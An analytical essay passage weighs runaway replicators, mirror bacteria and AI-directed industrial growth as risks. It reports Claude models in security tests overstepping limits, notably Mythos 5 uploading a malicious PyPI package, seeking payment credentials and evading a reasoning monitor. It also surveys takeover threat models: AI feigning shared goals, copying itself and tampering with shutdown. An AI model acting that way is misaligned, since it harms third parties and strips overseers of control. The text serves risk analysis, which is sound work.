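| Nobody detects and stops it in time | Very unlikely | Possible without special monitoring | Plausible |

The factory depends on imports. In a forest it would have wood, water and perhaps ore, but no refined steel or chips, so it would stop copying itself once its stocks ran out. A factory with full closure would not have this weakness, but it would still grow slowly. Starting at 100 tons and doubling once a year, it would take about 36 years to equal the mass of all living things, and satellites could see it throughout.

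The assembler fails for now because nobody can build one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, lists five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package. It would have to:

- move through its surroundings;
- protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- carry a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them;
- break down whatever it found into simple ingredients;
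- build copies from those ingredients.

The Canadian experiments demonstrate a small part of the last ability and rely on a large microscope for the rest. The safeguards described earlier, dependence on a broadcast signal or an artificial vitamin, would also keep an assembler from living in the wild, but only if its designers included them. Stopping a free-living assembler would require detecting it and defending against it. Nobody has built Freitas's defensive robots, or monitors that can recognise such machines in soil or air.

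### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, so its molecules would work together just as an ordinary bacterium's do.

An ordinary bacterium makes all its own machinery from simple nutrients, and a mirror-image bacterium would too. It would therefore have the closure that engineers have struggled to achieve in factories. Jones's doubt about improving on evolution also applies less here, because the builders would copy a design that evolution had already produced.

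In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems rely largely on the shapes of bacterial molecules to recognise and destroy bacteria, so many of these defences would probably fail against mirror-image molecules. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror cells, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans.

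A replicator can spread even if it reproduces more slowly than living things, provided it survives better. Suppose ordinary bacteria double every day but viruses and predators kill half of them, so their population stays level. If mirror bacteria doubled only once a week but almost nothing killed them, their population would still roughly double every week.

Finding food would be a more serious difficulty for mirror bacteria. They could not use most natural sugars and amino acids without further engineering, because these have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients, such as glycerol and acetate, have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on them. A photosynthetic mirror bacterium could grow on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. It is uncertain how fast any of them would grow in soil or in a human body, and testing this with live mirror bacteria would create the danger being studied.

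Mirror-image cells cannot yet replicate in the natural environment only because nobody has made one. Chemists have made mirror-image enzymes, but a living cell would also need mirror versions of its ribosomes, genome and membrane, all working together. In 2024, a group of scientists thought this was at least a decade away and would require large investments. AI could shorten that time if it speeds up the laboratory work.

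The scientists, some of whom had earlier worked towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, without strong evidence that they would be safe. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose group makes mirror-image enzymes, argued that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that restrictions should not stop research on mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs. The two positions are compatible if the restrictions apply only to cells that can replicate, because a mirror protein cannot replicate on its own.

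### Accident and deliberate construction

Freitas thought grey goo "highly unlikely" to arise solely by accident, because a robot that can digest every kind of living matter would take a long and purposeful effort to design. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology put the accidental risk from molecular manufacturing at zero. That is too strong in general but close to right for a desktop factory, because a copying error might jam an arm or spoil a part but would not add a shell, a way of moving and a digestive system.

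Freitas made an exception for deliberate experiments with artificial life, in which people let designs evolve towards greater independence. He also thought the first risk might come from a simpler replicator that consumes only one uniform, energy-rich material. His main example was the tyre rubber and asphalt on roads all over the world. Someone might develop such a machine for a useful purpose, such as clearing waste tyres, and an AI system could make it more dangerous, without any intention to cause harm, by improving its ability to find this material.

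Building grey goo on purpose would take great skill and bring little reward. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial value in it and only limited value to terrorists, but thought someone might use it for blackmail. The center also worried that hobbyists might release modified versions, as some people release computer viruses. Copying a published design takes much less skill than inventing one, so the danger would rise sharply after the first success.

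Freitas and Merkle would ban only unsafe replicators. They argue that banning all molecular manufacturing research would mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences. This is a weaker argument for making mirror bacteria, because researchers can study many defences with mirror molecules that cannot replicate.

Mirror bacteria would be built deliberately but might be released by accident. A laboratory might make them for harmless research or to produce drugs, then lose some through a leak or an infected worker. Making the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient might not stop them from spreading outside, because a large tank could still hold a few that had lost the dependence. The escape of just one of these might be enough to start the spread.

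## AI-directed industry that people could not stop

A factory that needs steel and chips cannot spread through a forest, but it could multiply inside an economy that sells both. People might lose control of such an industry in three ways:

- AI systems expand it against the wishes of the people who operate them;
- a government or small group uses it to overpower everyone else;
- rival countries or companies each let it grow for fear of falling behind, although all of them would prefer slower growth.

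The AI would have to malfunction for industry to expand against its operators' wishes, but not for it to expand under a dictator or among rivals. A dictator's factories would do what the dictator ordered, and rivals could each shut down their own factories but would choose not to.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. AI-directed industry would mostly belong in the first group. An army can destroy almost any factory, but a government may be unwilling to lose what the factory makes or to start a war with its owner.

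### Whether AI could do the physical work

For AI systems to run away with industry on their own, five things have to be true:

- AI can do all the necessary physical work;
- it seeks expansion that nobody authorised;
- it obtains energy, land and imported parts;
- the growth outruns detection and response;
- shutdown fails.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He thinks the machines are good enough for physical work. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

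These examples show that people can do skilled work with clumsy machines, but not whether AI can. Robots now on sale provide little evidence that it can. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly bought them for research or marketing. Binder himself wrote in August 2026 that AI was not close to doing everything people can do, and that he had tried and failed to automate his job.

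### AI that directs people and existing firms

AI may not need robots that can do everything, because it could get people to do the rest. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that AI could design the first capable robots and manage the human workers who build them. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a scenario in which American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to make robots with existing German factories and machines. In that case closure would hardly matter, since the AI could draw on the whole industrial economy. The AI would still need control over decisions about what to buy, what to build and whom to hire, but firms might willingly hand over those decisions because doing so makes them money.

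Suppose a robot maker lets an AI system manage its orders, hiring and production schedule, and the system hires a contractor to build a second plant without authorisation. The builders, the suppliers who ship motors and the accounts staff who pay the invoices would have no reason to suspect this. To discover it, somebody would have to compare the plant with what the directors had approved.

A large expansion would be hard to hide because it would involve so many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Workers can strike, quit or talk to journalists. This protection weakens as robots take over jobs, and it ends when people are no longer needed for the work.

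AI might also take over robots that people have already built. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile state or a rogue AI. In its example, hijacked robots, drones and vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services. Such an attack would require no new factories, but the robots would soon need charging, repairs and spare parts, so they are better suited to a single attack than to building an industry.

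In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar claim that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control. Other things being equal, faster industrial growth would therefore allow a takeover sooner. They give this as one of several reasons why speed matters, but do not list the routes or argue for the claim.

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants it depends on. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that his team set out to show that AI could not cause human extinction and found that it would be very hard but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose,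 and keep operating without human support.

One method his team considered plausible would need heavy industry to produce a few hundred million tons of certain very potent greenhouse gases. That amount, which is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the Earth uninhabitable. Another method, a combination of engineered diseases, would need far less equipment. Davidson and Hadshar's claim is therefore more convincing as an account of how an AI could stay in power than of how it could seize power.

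### Whether AI would seek to expand

More machines, energy and computers would help with almost any large goal, so an AI system might seek them whatever its goal was. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems whose goals conflict with people's might prefer to be in full control, and might pretend to share people's goals until they were hard to stop. In a more ordinary case, an AI told to meet a production target might order machines it had no permission to buy.

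No AI system is known to have tried to build up industry for itself. The most detailed evidence on how current models behave when exceeding a task's limits would help them complete it comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

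The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

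Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness.

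The assessment shows that the models pursued assigned tasks recklessly. It does not show that they manufactured anything without authorisation or wanted more resources than the task required. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination with other AI systems and no attempt to hide evidence. In the tests, the models also had instructions to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards.

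Mythos 5 looked for money and a new account because they would help it finish its task, and an AI given a production target could make unauthorised purchases for the same reason. In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to how they would behave in a real company.

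### Supplies, detection and shutdown

An AI system with access to a company's bank account could buy most of what it needed, because a young robot industry's orders would look like any other customer's. But a person has to sign for land and a grid connection, so the AI would need a cooperating or deceived company. Mythos 5, starting with nothing, failed to buy a phone number. Large orders would also attract attention. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of precision gears could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any of the gears.

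Misconduct in software can go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August because its first search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It also found that a monitor it was testing, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

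Factories are much harder to overlook. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. During the Second World War, the United States increased its annual output of fighter planes about 2.8-fold each year, doubling it about every eight months, according to Denain and Rivière. That expansion had the government's full support, and a secret one would probably start more slowly.

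People might see the factories, however, without realising that anything was wrong, because an unauthorised plant would not stand out if thousands of authorised ones were going up. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an attack would get the council's attention at once, but steady growth in factory orders might never reach its agenda.

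MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that shutdown could fail because the AI had copied itself elsewhere and tampered with the systems meant to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of the drastic measures that would then remain: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage to people, and any of the three might fail.

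But people can stop a factory without finding every copy of the AI that runs it. The building stays where it is, so a utility can cut its power or soldiers can occupy it. Stopping it would be much harder if the machines had their own power and weapons, or if people could not do without what they made. If AI-run plants produced most of a country's medicine, closing them could kill more people than leaving them running. The country would then face the first of Gruetzemacher's situations, in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly.

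The table gives examples of evidence that should change the assessment of each premise.

| Premise | More credible if | Less credible if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do the physical work | Robots run and repair a whole factory for a year with nobody on site | Robots still fail at wiring and repairs after AI has mastered office work |
| AI seeks unauthorised expansion | An AI managing a real business hides purchases or evades a spending limit | Models respect such limits in tests they cannot tell from real work |
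| AI obtains energy, land and parts | Firms let AI sign large contracts without approval | Suppliers check that a person has approved each large order |
| Growth outruns response | Factories copy themselves in weeks | Inspectors routinely match new plants to human approvals |
| Shutdown fails | Essential goods come only from AI-run plants | Operators regularly shut plants down in drills and restart them safely |

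### A state or small group that overpowers others

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. In general, if both sides grow equally fast from the same starting size, the leader's advantage is:

*production ratio* = 2^(*lead* ÷ *doubling time*)

If people consumed half of the output, Binder's doubling time would be 20 months, and a two-year lead would give a ratio of only about 2.3. The ratio also depends on how much industry each country starts with. A country that begins two years late with four times as much industry would draw level as soon as it began to grow at the same rate.

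Output matters because industry can switch to making weapons. Binder notes that American war planners funded input-output tables to find out how quickly it could do so. An automated economy would need no workers to make shells and drones and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a country could have more firepower than one with a much larger population.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output, but that growth came with new inventions, whereas growth in Binder's model comes from building more of the same factories. Doubling output that way could give a country twice as many of today's drones, but this would not amount to a 30-year lead in technology.

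Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, since a country with four times as many drones as its rival could still lose its cities. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if the leader developed good enough missile defences, it could strike first without fear of retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the defences were ready, so an industrial lead could cause a war well before the leader was strong enough to win.

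Davidson asks whether a country could dominate without any aggression, just by outgrowing the rest of the world. His argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. In his simplified model, a country's output after time *t* is:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. If one country starts twice as large as another, its output approaches infinity as the smaller country's output reaches only double its starting level. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but by then the gap could be enormous.

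Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks AI might give the United States that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Breaking off trade would be expensive for a country that could not make its own chips, but he thinks a fast-growing economy could make up the loss quickly.

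Davidson is more convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by putting their AI to work there. The new robots would then be in places like Germany from the start. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this only with a large and well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

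Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of machines and buildings and had nine months before competitors caught up with its AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double its holdings every month, reaching $512 trillion. With the one-year doubling time that Forethought expects at first, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. In August 2025 Davidson called it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world this way. He later added that it was somewhat more plausible if the company's AI had first improved itself far beyond human level.

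### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

The same industry could change who holds power inside a country. Binder argues that governments answer to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even dictators today depend on supporters who could abandon them, and that a police force and army of loyal machines would remove that check. They also suggest that a leading AI company could build an automated army from scratch, given how fast such an industry might grow.

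Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens' labour. Binder expects the early years of a robot boom to draw more people into factories, because machines would still be scarce, so citizens would keep their bargaining power for some time. That would be the time to settle who controls automated police and armies, since workers could still refuse to cooperate.

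People might also lose influence without anyone seizing power. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud compares people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the wealth from a huge new source went to others.

Authoritarian governments may have an advantage in this kind of growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such governments can make their people consume less, reinvest more and put up with more pollution. If so, power could shift away from democracies even if they developed the best AI. By Binder's doubling times, an economy that reinvests everything would grow to 32 times its original size in five years, and one that reinvests half would grow to 8 times.

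### Rivals who each keep growing

That fourfold gap would also worry a government that wanted to slow down. It might prefer every country to grow at the slower rate while people enjoyed half of the output. But if it expected its rival to reinvest everything, it would have to do the same or accept being a quarter of the rival's size within five years. The rival would reason the same way. Binder told Moorhouse that this is why competition makes restraint unstable.

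Binder thinks a complete ban would be very hard to enforce. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. Any country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years, so the temptation would never go away, and Binder concludes that some country would allow them.

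This makes a total ban look unlikely, but countries could agree to limit how fast industry grows. That would leave everyone most of the benefits and reduce the reward for cheating. Factories are also easier to inspect than software, and a small country that allowed such industry would still need chips and machine tools from a few suppliers, which could refuse to sell them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems trusted by both sides might one day enforce treaties that governments cannot enforce now. That would require AI that neither side could secretly influence, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

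Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions on robots that would not also weaken a country's economic position. They recommend designing robots for specialised jobs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. But they suggest that the United States consider defending its own robot industry against Chinese dominance, because dependence on Chinese robots could expose the country to spying and sabotage. Each side can have a sound security reason to build more robots in response to the other's.

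The amount of industry could itself cause the damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a world economy a thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many nuclear warheads. They also calculate that if people used fusion to generate half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. The economy would double many times before that point, giving countries chances to stop, but whether they did would depend on whether each believed the others would stop too.

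### Published estimates

The published probabilities are for related questions. Vermeer reported in 2025 that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, and his team doubted that such figures were useful for policy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published after GPT-5's release in August 2025, gives two expert estimates. One is a 40 to 60% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is broadly correct. The other is a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than humans within two years of matching them. The article's writer thought 10% seemed low.

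An intelligence explosion would not by itself build factories, so neither figure is an estimate of the chance of runaway industry. The same article notes that investors in financial markets do not seem to expect explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in 2023 that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was not justified.

Any estimate of the chance that AI systems will expand industry on their own would depend heavily on the probability assigned to each of the five premises. If each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. Today, a person could reasonably assign either probability to most of the premises.

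### Which danger needs the fewest unproven premises

| Danger | What would have to be true | Unproven premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals permit growth that none would choose alone | AI can do the physical work; attempts to limit growth fail; the growth does serious harm | 3 |
| A state or small group overpowers others | AI can do the physical work; it obeys the group; the group gains a decisive lead before others copy it; nobody intervenes in time | 4 |
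| AI systems expand industry against their operators' wishes | AI can do the physical work; it seeks unauthorised expansion; it obtains the inputs; growth outruns response; shutdown fails | 5 |

By this count of premises, rivalry is the easiest of the three scenarios to believe. It requires only that governments and companies keep competing as they do now, with much more productive machines. The count is a rough guide, because some premises are more doubtful than others and someone else might divide them differently. It also doesn't measure how bad each outcome would be. Rivals could still negotiate after years of excessive growth, but people might never recover from an AI takeover or a dictatorship with a robot army.

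The three dangers are also connected. Countries racing to expand would develop robots that can do all the work, let AI systems buy land and parts without waiting for approval, and hesitate to shut anything down. If an AI system then tried to expand against its operators' wishes, most of the other conditions would already be in place.
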